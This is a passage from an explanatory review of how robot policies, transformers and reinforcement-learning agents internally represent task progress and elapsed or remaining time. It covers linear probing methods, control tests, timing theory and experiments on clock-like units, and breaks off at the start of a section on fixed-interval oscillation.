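# Internal representations of task progress and time in policies, world models and AI agents

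## What progress and clock variables are and how they are detected

Many AI systems work in steps. A robot controller issues one short burst of movement after another, a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a coding system alternates between editing files and running tests. At each step, the system's neural network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can sometimes use these numbers to estimate how far a task has come, how long it has run or how much of it remains, even though nobody trained the network to report this. The internal quantities that make these estimates possible are called progress variables and clock variables.

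The robot controller π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, learned mainly by imitation (Black, Brown and colleagues, *π0.5*, 2025). Given the current camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, the model learned to produce the movements recorded in demonstrations. It receives no step count or earlier images. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, took a version of π0.5 adapted to ten simulated tabletop tasks, saved its activations throughout successful demonstrations and fitted a linear function to them. The function predicted fairly accurately what fraction of each demonstration remained.

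Imitation was not the whole of the training. Black and colleagues also labelled longer tasks by hand with the names of their subtasks, such as picking up a plate, trained the model to predict those names, and mixed in captions and questions about images from the web. None of these labels is a number for progress. The subtask names do mark stages of a task, however, so it would be too strong to say that π0.5 learned about stages from copying movements alone. (The model also has an internal index that engineers call time. It numbers the rounds of refinement that turn random noise into one movement, and has nothing to do with the length of the task.)

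### Elapsed time, remaining time and progress

A policy is a model that maps observations to actions. One example is π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which is a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. A world model predicts the next observation, usually given an action. An agent is a system that acts over many steps towards a goal. An episode is one attempt at a task, from first step to last, and T is its length in steps.

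In a task that lasts T steps, the elapsed time after t steps is t and the remaining time is T − t. A clock variable is an internal quantity that tracks elapsed or remaining time, regardless of what has been achieved. A progress variable instead tracks task progress, which is how much of the task is done, however long it took. Calendar time, the date and hour in the outside world, is separate from both. An agent may keep an exact count of its steps and have no information about what year it is.

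The quantities come apart as soon as episodes differ in length. Take step 50 of a short episode and of a long one:

| At step 50 | Episode of 100 steps | Episode of 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, t | 50 | 50 |
| Remaining time, T − t | 50 | 150 |
| Fraction of time used, t/T | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Fraction of time left, 1 − t/T | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A step counter has the same value in both columns. A variable that differs between them must depend on something other than the step count, such as how the scene looks or how the instruction is worded.

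If every episode in a dataset lasts exactly 100 steps, then t/T is t/100, and a step counter alone predicts it perfectly. Mixing episode lengths only partly solves this problem. With equal numbers of 100-step and 200-step episodes, a linear fit on the step number alone still explains about 76% of the variance in t/T.

Another difficulty with t/T is that T is known only once the episode is over. At step 50, nobody can be certain whether the gripper will drop the cup at step 80 and need another sixty steps to recover it. The label depends on what happens later, and the activations at step 50 can at best carry an estimate of that, so some error is unavoidable even for a very good model. The exception is a fixed time limit. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) points out that if the limit never varies, elapsed time is all an agent needs, and the agent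 can measure it from the start of the episode.

Most studies still measure progress as t/T or 1 − t/T, because both can be computed from any recorded episode without extra labeling. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) notes that such labels equate achievement with elapsed time. This holds for successful demonstrations, but only roughly. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, describe a robot that smooths a garment, then loses its grip and wrinkles it again while t/T keeps rising. In T-shirt folding, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, found that a fully flattened shirt can be labeled anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took.

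How much this matters depends on what the label is used for. Zhao and colleagues corrected the labels by averaging over similar-looking moments in other episodes, and the corrected values correlated at 0.98 with the raw ones. A high correlation was to be expected, because their method limits how far a label can move. Yet at 13.4% of frames the corrected progress fell over the next 1.7 seconds or so, which t/T can never do. The label is therefore serviceable as a guide to the overall course of an episode, but it is least accurate at slips and stalls, when time passes but the task doesn't advance.

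### Reading a quantity with a probe

Researchers usually detect progress and clock variables with a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They run recorded episodes through the model without changing it and save the activations at some layer as a vector z. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models and VLAs, z is typically taken from the residual stream, the running vector at each token that every layer adds to. Bhardwaj and colleagues average this vector over all the tokens in the input at each moment. Each saved vector gets a label, here 1 − t/T, and the researchers fit weights w and a constant b so that w·z + b is as close as possible to the labels. If the fitted probe also predicts the labels of episodes not used in the fitting, the quantity is decodable.

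The test episodes have to be held out whole. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a probe fitted to frames 50 and 52 can get frame 51 right just by recognising the episode. The same problem occurs in decoding brain recordings. *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (2024) shows that slow drift in a signal can produce high accuracy by itself when parts of one continuous recording are in both the training set and the test set. Bhardwaj and colleagues held out a fifth of their episodes in full.

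Papers in this literature often report two scores, mean absolute error and R squared (R²). Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and label. Always guessing 0.5 for t/T, which runs evenly from 0 to 1, gives an error of 0.25. R² is one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error of always guessing the average label. It is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a probe that does no better than guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. On the task of adding a condiment to a dish, the probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues reached an R² of 0.807 and a mean absolute error of 0.103 on episodes unlike those in its training set. A linear function of the raw observations had an R² of −2,627.7 and a mean absolute error of 11.97.

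In the second pair of numbers, this function did worse than a constant guess, which would have scored about 0. It therefore failed to find progress and also made wildly inaccurate predictions on unfamiliar input. π0.5 computes its activations from those same observations, so the observations already contained the information about progress. The network puts that information in a form that a linear function can read.

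A good score may also reflect the probe more than the model, since a flexible enough function can learn almost any labelling. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured this with a control task, in which every word in a vocabulary is given a random grammatical tag that a probe can predict only by memorising. The paper defines selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The neural network's slightly higher accuracy on real tags is therefore very little evidence about the model under study.

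To test probes for progress, Bhardwaj and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels 1 − t/T across all activations and retrained the same probes, from linear ones up to networks with 1,024 hidden units. They found a large gap between true and shuffled labels throughout. This test is milder than Hewitt and Liang's original, which gives each word a fixed random tag that a probe can memorise and apply in new sentences. Labels shuffled frame by frame follow no rule, so no probe of any size can predict them on new episodes. More importantly, shuffling breaks the activations' link to the step number as well as to progress, so a model that contained only a step counter would pass.

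*Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting leaked test questions in training data, argues that probe accuracy is meaningful only relative to a declared control. Besides shuffled labels, it uses as a control the strongest classifier that can be built from superficial differences in the data. For progress, the equivalent would be the best predictor built from the step number alone. The paper also cautions that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at that layer.

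Researchers can also design episodes to test whether a model tracks progress by counting steps or by what it sees. *Rethink Before You Execute* (2026) trained a progress monitor for robots on mirrored sequences, in which the same scene occurs at two different times and so has two different labels. A step counter would fit those labels perfectly. The monitor received the step number as an input but still learned nothing usable, so the paper concludes that the monitor's estimates on ordinary tasks depend on the visual state. Because this monitor was trained on time labels, the result does not carry over to models that never saw any, but the same design can be used to test them.

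### Three grades of claim

Saying that a network "represents" progress can mean several things. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish three, using the example of a robot told to pick up a red mug. The quantity of interest is the height of whichever object the robot is told to pick up.

**Weak decodability** means that a probe predicts the quantity on new episodes of the same kind it was fitted on. If the red mug was the target in all of these episodes, the probe can succeed by tracking the mug's height, regardless of the instruction.

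**Strong decodability** means that the same probe, without refitting, still gives the right value after the experimenter changes an input that the quantity depends on. If the instruction asks for the blue bowl instead and the image stays the same, the probe's output should change to the bowl's height. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) applies this principle to its probe labels for π0.5 and a second VLA, GR00T. When the instruction changes from ketchup to milk, the correct label also changes to milk.

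The right value is harder to state for progress. If the arm is carrying a pear to the plate and the instruction now asks for an apple, it is unclear how much of the task is done. Bhardwaj and colleagues count none of it as done, and admit that this is a stand-in. They got a reading that responds to the instruction only by fitting a new probe to examples with swapped instructions, which stretches their own definition.

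Another way to change the input is to hold the robot still for fifty steps, which should advance a clock variable but leave a progress variable unchanged. For π0.5, the result follows from the design, because the model sees only the present moment and a pause leaves its input and activations unchanged. The probe therefore cannot be reading a running count of steps, but it could still be reading only the point at which such a scene usually occurs in a demonstration.

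**Steerability** means that altering the quantity inside the model alters behaviour as a real change would. Suppose the probe reads p and the experimenter wants p′. The edit is

z′ = z + (p′ − p) w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is w·w, the squared length of the probe's weight vector. Applied to z′, the probe's reading shifts by exactly p′ − p. That much is algebra and would hold for a meaningless w too. The test is whether the model then acts as it does when it really observes a scene with the value p′. For progress, this means pushing the reading forward by a fifth of the episode and comparing the resulting movements with those from that later point in the demonstration.

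Bhardwaj and colleagues could not steer π0.5 in this way, but the method can work in the same model. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) used edits along probe directions to keep other features of the model's behaviour within set limits, in simulation and on a real arm. Its notions of feature-observability and feature-controllability are forerunners of the three grades. The negative result for progress comes from only one direction, at one layer, with one size of push, and later layers may not use the direction from which a probe reads progress best.

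The grades don't form a single scale from easy reading up to use by the model, because how easily a probe can read a variable doesn't establish whether the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) demonstrates this in a vision model trained to count objects, by transplanting activations from one image's run into another's. In the last layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the patches showing objects, yet transplanting those patches left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, the count was only weakly readable from the same patches, but transplanting them flipped the answer. Evidence that a model uses a variable therefore has to come from interventions.

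### What "without temporal labels" can mean

Some systems learn progress from explicit targets, so a progress variable is expected in them. According to Zhao and colleagues, π0.5's successor π*0.6 learns a value function, an estimate of how well the task is going, and Gemini Robotics 1.5 uses stage progress to judge completion. Systems without such targets can still differ greatly in how much they need to keep track of time.

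Some tasks require an agent to keep time without giving it a clock. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), agents were rewarded for measuring an interval and then reproducing it, which practically required a counter. The researchers found one in the activity of the 128 memory units of the agent that had a memory.

In other tasks, timing matters even though the reward is not defined in terms of time. Pardo and colleagues give a toy example with two states. The agent starts in state A, where waiting earns nothing. Jumping to state B earns 1, but the agent can't leave B and loses 1 for every further step. If k steps remain after the jump, the total reward is 1 − k, so the best plan is to wait until the last step to jump. An agent with no access to the time can't carry out that plan, and does best never to jump. In their experiments, Pardo and colleagues supply the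 remaining time as an input. An agent with a memory but without that input would benefit from learning to keep its own count.

Sometimes the task does not require timing at all. To copy a demonstration, π0.5 must represent whether the pear is already in the gripper, because the next movement depends on it, but it does not need to represent that 40% of the episode remains. If a probe can read that fraction, it is a by-product of representing the scene. This is the most spontaneous case, and it gives the least reason to expect the model to use the fraction.

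The architecture often supplies part of a clock. Many transformers receive each token's position as an input. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) also adds a learned code for the step of the episode to every token, so finding elapsed time in such a policy means recovering an input. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) could decode absolute position from models that never received it. They conjecture that causal attention, which lets a token draw only on the tokens before it, allows the models to infer position from the number of available predecessors. Among recurrent networks, *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* (2025) reports units that ramp steadily or respond at particular moments, although training barely changed the internal dynamics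 that produce them. For a language-model agent, position in the text is a rough clock because one step may add ten tokens and the next ten thousand, but position and elapsed steps increase together over a long episode.

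## When a task requires its solver to track time

A model needs to track time when two moments that look the same call for different actions or predictions. If the current scene already shows everything relevant, a clock adds nothing. Results from control, prediction and reinforcement learning make this condition exact enough to determine whether a clock variable would help with a given task.

### Acting before a deadline

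Suppose an agent earns a steady income in an episode of known length T. Once, at a random step, it gets an offer to give up 1 unit now for 1 extra unit in every later step. With T − t steps left, counting the present one, accepting gives up 1 unit and brings in T − t − 1, for a net gain of T − t − 2. The agent should accept if more than two steps remain and refuse at the last step. If exactly two remain, the choice makes no difference. Because the offer looks the same at every step, a rule that depends only on how it looks cannot always choose correctly.

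If the episode instead ends with probability 0.1 after each step, the expected number of later steps is 0.9/0.1 = 9, whether the agent is at the first step or the hundredth. Accepting gains 8 units on average at every step, so the agent does not need to track time.

Pardo and colleagues call the first situation state aliasing, meaning that states which differ only in remaining time look identical. An agent without a clock can only treat the cut-off as random, and the apparent probability of a cut-off in each state depends on the agent's own behaviour. For example, the episode appears to end from the starting state with probability 1/T if the agent stays there for all T steps, but never ends there if the agent always leaves at once.

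The best action often depends on both progress and remaining time. In one test problem, a car sits in a slow queue, nine slots from its exit. Waiting is safe and moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8 but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. With plenty of time, waiting is almost certain to succeed. With only nine steps left, the car must advance at every step. It does so with probability 0.002 if it always waits and 0.134 if it always overtakes. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to adapt to both its distance from the exit and the time left, while agents without that input settled on various fixed mixtures of safe and dangerous moves.

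Pardo and colleagues also trained a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an extra input. Nearly all the tasks had a limit of 1,000 steps. The extra input improved performance on several of them, most clearly when later rewards counted as much as earlier ones. Agents without it often failed to learn stably in that setting. With a limit of 300 steps, a one-legged hopping robot that had the input learned to gain a little distance by throwing itself forward just before time ran out, when falling no longer mattered.

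Agents without the time input still often did fairly well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons: the time limit may be so long that agents rarely reach it, the same state may rarely recur at different times, or the scene may contain a proxy for elapsed time, such as the distance covered.

Whether a time limit in training makes a clock useful depends on whether the algorithm treats the timeout as a real ending. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state partly from the estimated value of the next one, and at a time limit they usually set the value of the future to zero. Pardo and colleagues instead kept estimating future value at the limit, as if the episode had continued. Trained this way on episodes of only 200 steps, the hopper kept going for at least a million. These experiments gave the agent its clock, so they measure how useful that information is. They do not test whether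 reward alone can teach a network to build a counter.

### Predicting the end

A model that only predicts has to estimate the hazard, which is the probability that the episode ends now, given that it has lasted this long. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, worked out what a predictor must remember about a renewal process, in which events recur and the gaps between them are independent draws from one distribution. Episodes laid end to end form a renewal process whose events are the final steps. If F(n) is the probability that exactly n uneventful steps precede the end, and w(n) is the probability that at least n do, the hazard after n uneventful steps is F(n)/w(n).

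| Hazard at | Lengths 1 to 10 equally likely | Ends with probability 0.1 at each step | Two hidden stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Step 5 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Step 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Predictor must remember | the count | nothing | the count |

Marzen and Crutchfield prove that the number of steps since the last event is always enough for the best prediction, since nothing earlier improves it. They also show when a predictor needs less. If the hazard is constant, the predictor needs no memory. If the hazard varies at first and then settles, the predictor can stop counting at that point, and if the hazard repeats in a cycle, it needs only the position in the cycle. In all other cases, the best predictor has to distinguish every count. For episodes of exactly 100 steps, that takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of memory.

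The last column of the table is a case of their "Simple Nonunifilar Source". The task has two stages, each of which finishes with probability 0.5 at every step, and the predictor cannot see which stage is under way. Although the process itself keeps no count, the predictor has to, because elapsed time is its only evidence about the stage. If the stage were visible, the hazard would be 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and counting would be unnecessary. A clock variable can therefore substitute for a progress variable that the model cannot observe. The count also need not stay exact for long. The hazard is 0.476 after 20 steps without the task finishing and 0.488 after 40, so a predictor that stops counting at 20 loses very little accuracy.

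The analysis so far assumes a known distribution of episode lengths. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) instead treats the hazard as constant within an episode but unknown, and models the uncertainty with a gamma distribution. The expected hazard after surviving for a time t is then α/(β + t). With α = 1 and β = 10, it starts at 0.1 and falls to 0.05 after 10 steps and 0.01 after 90, because long survival is evidence that the true hazard is low. Elapsed time therefore matters again, but unlike with a deadline, the agent should expect to have more time left the longer the episode has lasted.

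These results describe the best possible predictor, and a real model may be good without being optimal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version for that case. Take two histories that end in the same observation, one early in an episode and one late, and ask the agent to bet on whether the episode will end within five steps. Let the probability be 10% in the early case and 90% in the late one. An agent whose memory is identical in both cases must bet the same way in both, so it wins half the time on average where it could have won 90% of the time, a shortfall of 44%. In general, if a share q of test cases contains such a conflict, and the two probabilities lie at least g above and below one half, the average shortfall is at least

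q · 2g / (1 + 2g)

An agent that does better than this must distinguish early from late. The theorem applies only to distinctions that the agent's success depends on, so it gives no reason to expect an internal clock in a task where success doesn't depend on the time.

Some evidence suggests that trained transformers hold the information an optimal predictor would need. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. The best predictor of such a sequence maintains a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. A belief state can encode a count. In the two-stage task, for example, the probability of still being in the first stage after n uneventful steps is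 1/(n + 1).

For a process with three hidden states, Shai and colleagues recovered the belief states from the transformer's last layer with a linear fit. The fit also worked on held-out inputs but failed when they shuffled the belief states among the inputs. A second process repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that depends on them, so a predictor has to infer its place in a three-step cycle. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same prediction for the next symbol, but the transformer still represented them differently. Distances between its representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). For this process, the linear fit succeeded only when it used all layers together, so a probe at the final layer would have missed the structure. A three-step cycle is very short, so applying this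 result to a counter that runs over a long episode is an extrapolation.

### Value and remaining time

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. A reward k steps away usually counts for γ^k of its size, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) explains that this discounting is equivalent to a constant, known hazard. With γ = 0.99, the agent acts as if there were a 1% chance at each step of losing all later reward.

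Discounting builds remaining time into value. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, probed robot policies for a target v that equals γ^(T−1−t) at step t of a successful run, with γ = 0.99, and 0 throughout a failed run. The exponent is the number of steps after the present one. The last state scores 1, a state 50 steps earlier scores 0.605, and one 100 steps earlier scores 0.366. On successful runs, a logarithm turns the score back into time:

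T − 1 − t = ln v / ln γ

A probe that predicts value on successful runs alone may therefore be decoding remaining time, and no analysis of those runs can settle whether it decodes value or time. Using a linear probe hardly helps, because the value curve is almost straight over short stretches. At 25 steps before the last, the target is 0.778, while a straight line from 0.605 at 50 steps before the last to 1 at the last step would give 0.803.

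Separating remaining time from value requires failed runs. As a run approaches a timeout at step 300, its remaining time falls to zero while its value stays at 0. One step before the end, the value target is 0 for a failed run and 0.99 for a successful one. In Zhang and colleagues' data from 1,400 successful and failed runs, a linear fit on the fraction of the run remaining explained only about 3% of the variance in the value target.

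Zhang and colleagues found value-like signals in several robot policies. For one of them, π0.5, they also compared states from the same task and step, and the probe still usually ranked the state with the higher target first. This rules out elapsed time as the explanation but does not fully rule out remaining time, because they counted any pair whose targets differed by at least 0.20. For example, two successful runs of 101 and 151 steps have targets of 0.605 and 0.366 at step 50, so they qualify even though they differ only in how soon they succeed. A stricter test would pair each state from a successful run with one from a failed run that has the same number of steps left.

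Value can also fall as the end approaches. If an agent earns a reward of 1 per step for keeping a pole upright until a time limit, its value with γ = 0.99 is about 100 with 1,000 steps left, 95 with 300 left and 39.5 with 50 left. On a pole-balancing task, Pardo and colleagues found that agents given the remaining time as an input learned this decline, while agents without it learned a constant value. The same measure of time may therefore produce both this decline and a value signal that rises towards a goal.

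### Position without a position input

Transformers that read text from left to right can get a clock from their architecture, whether or not the task requires one. Haviv and colleagues probed models with 1.3 billion parameters and no position codes. Omitting the codes hurt performance only slightly. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 13.10, compared with 13.05 for models with learned position codes and 12.51 for the best alternative. Probes found no positional information at the first layer, but by the middle layers they could predict a token's position about as well as in the model with learned codes, though less precisely late in the text. Models whose attention runs in both directions did not get positional information this way. Their perplexity was 147 without position codes and about 4 with them.

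Haviv and colleagues also found evidence that the models use word order. When they shuffled the tokens before a given one, the loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. This doesn't show that the models use their count of the earlier tokens.

Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, corrects both the history and the explanation of this finding, tracing it back to 2019 and pointing out that it requires more than one layer. At the third token, a single attention layer has the same set of tokens as input whether the text began "a, b, c" or "b, a, c". A second layer can distinguish the two orders because the first layer's output at position one came from "a" in one case and "b" in the other.

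Counting tokens is easier than recovering their order. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) describes how an attention head that weights all earlier positions equally computes the fraction of them that meet some condition. If only the first token meets it, the result at position m is 1/m. This value can track position early in a sequence, but it becomes less useful later because it changes so little from one position to the next. It drops by about 0.009 between positions 10 and 11, and by about a millionth between positions 1,000 and 1,001.

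A transformer may not have to learn to track its position in a sequence. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023, *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*) fed random vectors to a transformer with random, untrained weights and could decode position from its activations. At each position, an untrained attention head averages almost evenly over the vectors up to that point. The average of m independent vectors has a variance proportional to 1/m, so the variance of the head's output falls as the sequence goes on. In a trained model, they found the same decline in the lowest layer but not in the higher ones.

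Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose a different source of position information. Averages over the first 20 and the first 21 tokens include almost all the same tokens, so activations at neighbouring positions are more alike than those far apart. This similarity appeared after the first attention layer in both untrained and trained models, and after training it tracked position better than the variance did. In the last layer of one trained model, the variance even put positions in the wrong order. Both accounts can be true, at different layers. Either way, decoding elapsed time from a transformer is evidence of what it learned from its task only if the same probe does worse on an untrained copy.

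### What the theory leaves open

When a task requires a clock, theory determines which moments the model must tell apart, but not how it must represent them. Nayebi proves that if two agents come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance on the same tests and draw no unnecessary distinctions, each one's memory is an invertible recoding of the other's. For example, the number of steps taken, n, the number of steps left before a fixed limit, and 1/(n + 1) are invertible recodings of one another. A linear probe fitted to the step count would succeed on the first two but do poorly on the third over a long episode, although all three contain the same information.

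Architecture also affects the form of the representation. An exact belief state is updated one symbol at a time, with each update depending on the last, while attention sums contributions from all earlier symbols in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives the sum that a single attention layer can compute, which differs from the exact belief state.

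The theory also does not establish that training will produce a clock. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can compute with the performance of trained models. Predictions that a task is hard were right much more often than predictions that it is easy, because the second kind tends to rely on hand-built solutions that training may never reach. Small transformers could not fit their training data on parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones). But they learned to judge whether ones outnumber zeros, even on longer strings than those in training. Some theories rule this task out because it requires aggregating over the whole input. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) reports that transformers without position codes can express the same functions as those with them, but they develop positional information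 more slowly and had higher perplexity throughout a training run of 16 billion tokens.

The benefit of a clock may also be too small for training to produce one. In the investment example with T = 10 and the offer equally likely at every step, an agent that always accepts gains 3.5 units on average, and one with a perfect clock gains 3.6. If the offer costs 5 units instead of 1, an agent without a clock does best by always refusing, which gains nothing, while one with a perfect clock gains 1 unit on average. Optimal play requires a clock at either price, but the clock adds ten times as much to the average gain at the higher price.

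## Agents trained by reinforcement learning on timing tasks

Theory does not settle whether training produces a clock or what form the clock takes. Several groups have studied both questions by rewarding small neural networks for good timing without giving them the time as an input. Most of the agents learn to keep time, but they use quite different methods, one of which needs no memory.

### Counting up and counting down

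In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents*, the agent views a simulated screen and moves its gaze in small steps. A red cue flashes, followed 10 to 100 frames later (about 0.17 to 1.67 seconds) by a yellow one. The agent must then wait for the same length of time before moving its gaze onto a target. It earns a reward if its wait matches the delay within a tolerance, which narrows as the agent succeeds. The delay changes at random between trials, so the agent can't rely on a single memorised duration.

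One version of the agent had a long short-term memory (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries the values of its 128 units from one frame to the next. It learned the task almost perfectly and could reproduce delays it had not seen in training. To find out how, the researchers computed the first principal component of the units' activity, the single weighted sum that captures the most variation. This sum rises steadily after the red cue and falls after the yellow cue, returning to its starting value after a time equal to the interval between the cues.

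For a delay of s frames, the component is roughly proportional to t at t frames after the red cue, and to s − u at u frames after the yellow cue. It therefore tracks elapsed time while the agent measures the delay and remaining time while the agent waits. The agent can move when the component returns to its baseline, without storing s separately and comparing it with a second count. A probe that used only this component to predict the time since the red cue would give wrong answers from halfway through the trial, when the component starts to fall. The evidence that the agent acts on the component is that its return to baseline coincides with the movement, since the researchers did not test whether altering the component would shift the agent's timing.

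### The screen as a clock

A second version of the agent had no memory, so its action depended only on the current frame. It also learned the task, but more slowly. Its waits varied more, were too close to the average for the shortest and longest delays, and matched unfamiliar delays less well.

The gaze recordings show how the memoryless agent timed the interval. After the red cue, it moved its gaze along a fixed path. At the yellow cue, it left that path and followed a second one to the target. Its position on the first path represented the elapsed time, and the point where it left determined how long the second path took. The agent with a memory kept its gaze near the centre while it measured the delay. The paper calls the memoryless strategy "autostigmergy", after stigmergy, the biological term for coordination through changes to the environment. It compares the strategy with that of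 rats that learned to time an interval by developing a stereotyped series of movements.

The hidden units of the memoryless agent also varied with the interval. The network keeps nothing from one frame to the next, but the current view shows where the agent is looking, so a probe could still decode time from the network's activations. The same could happen in any policy that observes its own body position, including robot policies without memory.

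Another experiment shortened the segments over which the learning algorithm assigned credit for rewards, from 100 frames to 10. The memoryless agent did much worse, while the agent with a memory was unaffected. The agent with a memory could still adjust that memory by propagating errors back through 100 frames, but the memoryless agent could learn the early part of a gaze path only from a reward that came much later.

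### A random memory that works as well

The researchers also froze the LSTM at its random initial weights and trained only the visual network that feeds it and the layers that turn its output into actions. This agent learned the task as well as the one with a trained LSTM.

A frozen random recurrent network can support timing because its activity keeps changing for some time after a cue. As long as each moment produces a different pattern, the later layers can learn which pattern calls for a movement. A "learned" clock can therefore mean that training built a counter, or that training found a use for changes that would have happened anyway. Good timing alone does not distinguish the two. The comparison covered only performance, so it also does not show whether the frozen network's activity rises and falls like that of the trained one.

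*State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors* compared two initialisations for agents trained to pick the longest of three stimuli. The agents' memory was a state-space model, a recurrent network with a linear update. One group started from HiPPO, an initialisation designed to give the units a wide range of timescales, and reached 88.1% accuracy. About 21% of this group's units peaked at a particular moment and 62% ramped up or down, and the peaks formed an ordered sequence even before training. Agents with a random initialisation reached similar accuracy but never developed such a sequence, although their memory parameters changed about 12 times as much, in relative terms, as those of the HiPPO group. In this model, the clock-like units came from the initialisation and were not needed for the task.

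The same paper shows that several kinds of time signal can come from one mechanism. Each unit's state is a complex number. Between stimuli, the network multiplies it at every step by a constant of size one, which turns it through a fixed angle θ. The visible activity is the real part, cos(θt + φ), where φ is the starting angle. Over a delay of 20 steps, different angles give very different pictures:

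| Turn per step, θ | Starting angle, φ | Activity during the delay | Resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9° | 0° | Falls from 1 to −1 | A ramp |
| 9° | −90° | Rises from 0 to 1 at step 10, then falls to 0 | A unit tuned to one moment |
| 90° | 0° | Peaks every 4 steps | An oscillator |

### Time cells and ramping cells

Neuroscientists call a neuron a time cell if it fires at a particular moment in an interval, and a ramping cell if its activity steadily rises or falls. In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) looked for both kinds of cell among the 128 LSTM units of trained agents, then disabled the ones they found. In the timing task, two stimuli appeared in turn, each lasting 10 to 40 steps, and the agent had to pick the longer one. In the other task, which tested only memory, the agent saw one of two stimuli and, after 40 empty steps, had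 to choose the one it had not seen. Agents learned both tasks almost perfectly.

Ramping cells and time cells appeared in both tasks. Ramping cells were more common in the task that required timing, while time cells were about equally common in both. In untrained networks, almost every unit counted as a time cell and none as a ramping cell. A unit counts as a time cell if its average activity carries more information about time than 99% of shuffled versions and the pattern repeats across trials. Any network whose activity drifts in the same way on every trial will meet this criterion. Time cells defined this way are therefore poor evidence that a network has learned to keep time, and ramping cells are somewhat better evidence.

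Lin and colleagues attribute the ramps in the memory task to value estimation. Their agents discount later rewards by 1% per step, so the expected value of a reward of 1 rises from about 0.67 to 1 over a 40-step wait. To test this explanation, they gave agents separate networks for estimating value and choosing actions. Many of these agents failed to learn. In those that succeeded, the value network contained time cells and ramping cells but did not appear to encode which stimulus had come first. The action network's units oscillated and distinguished the two stimuli, but almost none ramped. This is good evidence that predicting a delayed reward can produce a clock variable even when choosing the right action does not require one.

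To find out what the cells contribute, Lin and colleagues disabled units in two ways. In the "lesion" experiments, they held selected units at zero while the network ran, which also changed the activity of the other units. In the "silencing" experiments, they replayed the activity of a normal run with the selected units set to zero, which affected only the layers that read from the memory. Lesions reduced performance, and many more units had to be silenced to reduce it by a similar amount. In both cases, disabling time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units had much the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that these cells matter mostly because they help to sustain the activity of the whole network, which the policy reads as a distributed code.

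However, the comparison between cell types is not very sensitive. A large share of the units qualified as time or ramping cells, so a random selection contained many of them, and when a category had too few units, the experimenters added units from outside it. Setting a unit to zero also removes any other information it carries. A more specific test would shift only the time signal and check whether the agent then judges a stimulus to have lasted longer.

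A linear decoder fitted only to correct trials predicted elapsed time just as accurately on trials that the agent got wrong, so a faulty clock during the stimulus is unlikely to have caused the errors. Lin and colleagues take this to show that the encoding of time is separate from the timing behaviour. However, the agent may still use the clock and make its errors when remembering the first duration or comparing it with the second.

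In another version of the memory task, the agent could walk around a small arena during the delay. Its units still looked like time cells, but shuffling time in the analysis did not significantly reduce the information they carried, while shuffling location did. Their apparent time signal was therefore largely a position signal, as it was in the agent that moved its gaze.

### Oscillation at a fixed interval

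In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to watch a video and mark every fourth frame. The agent gained a point for each correct mark and lost one for each wrong or missing mark. Other agents learned intervals of two, three and five frames, so all the intervals were very short.

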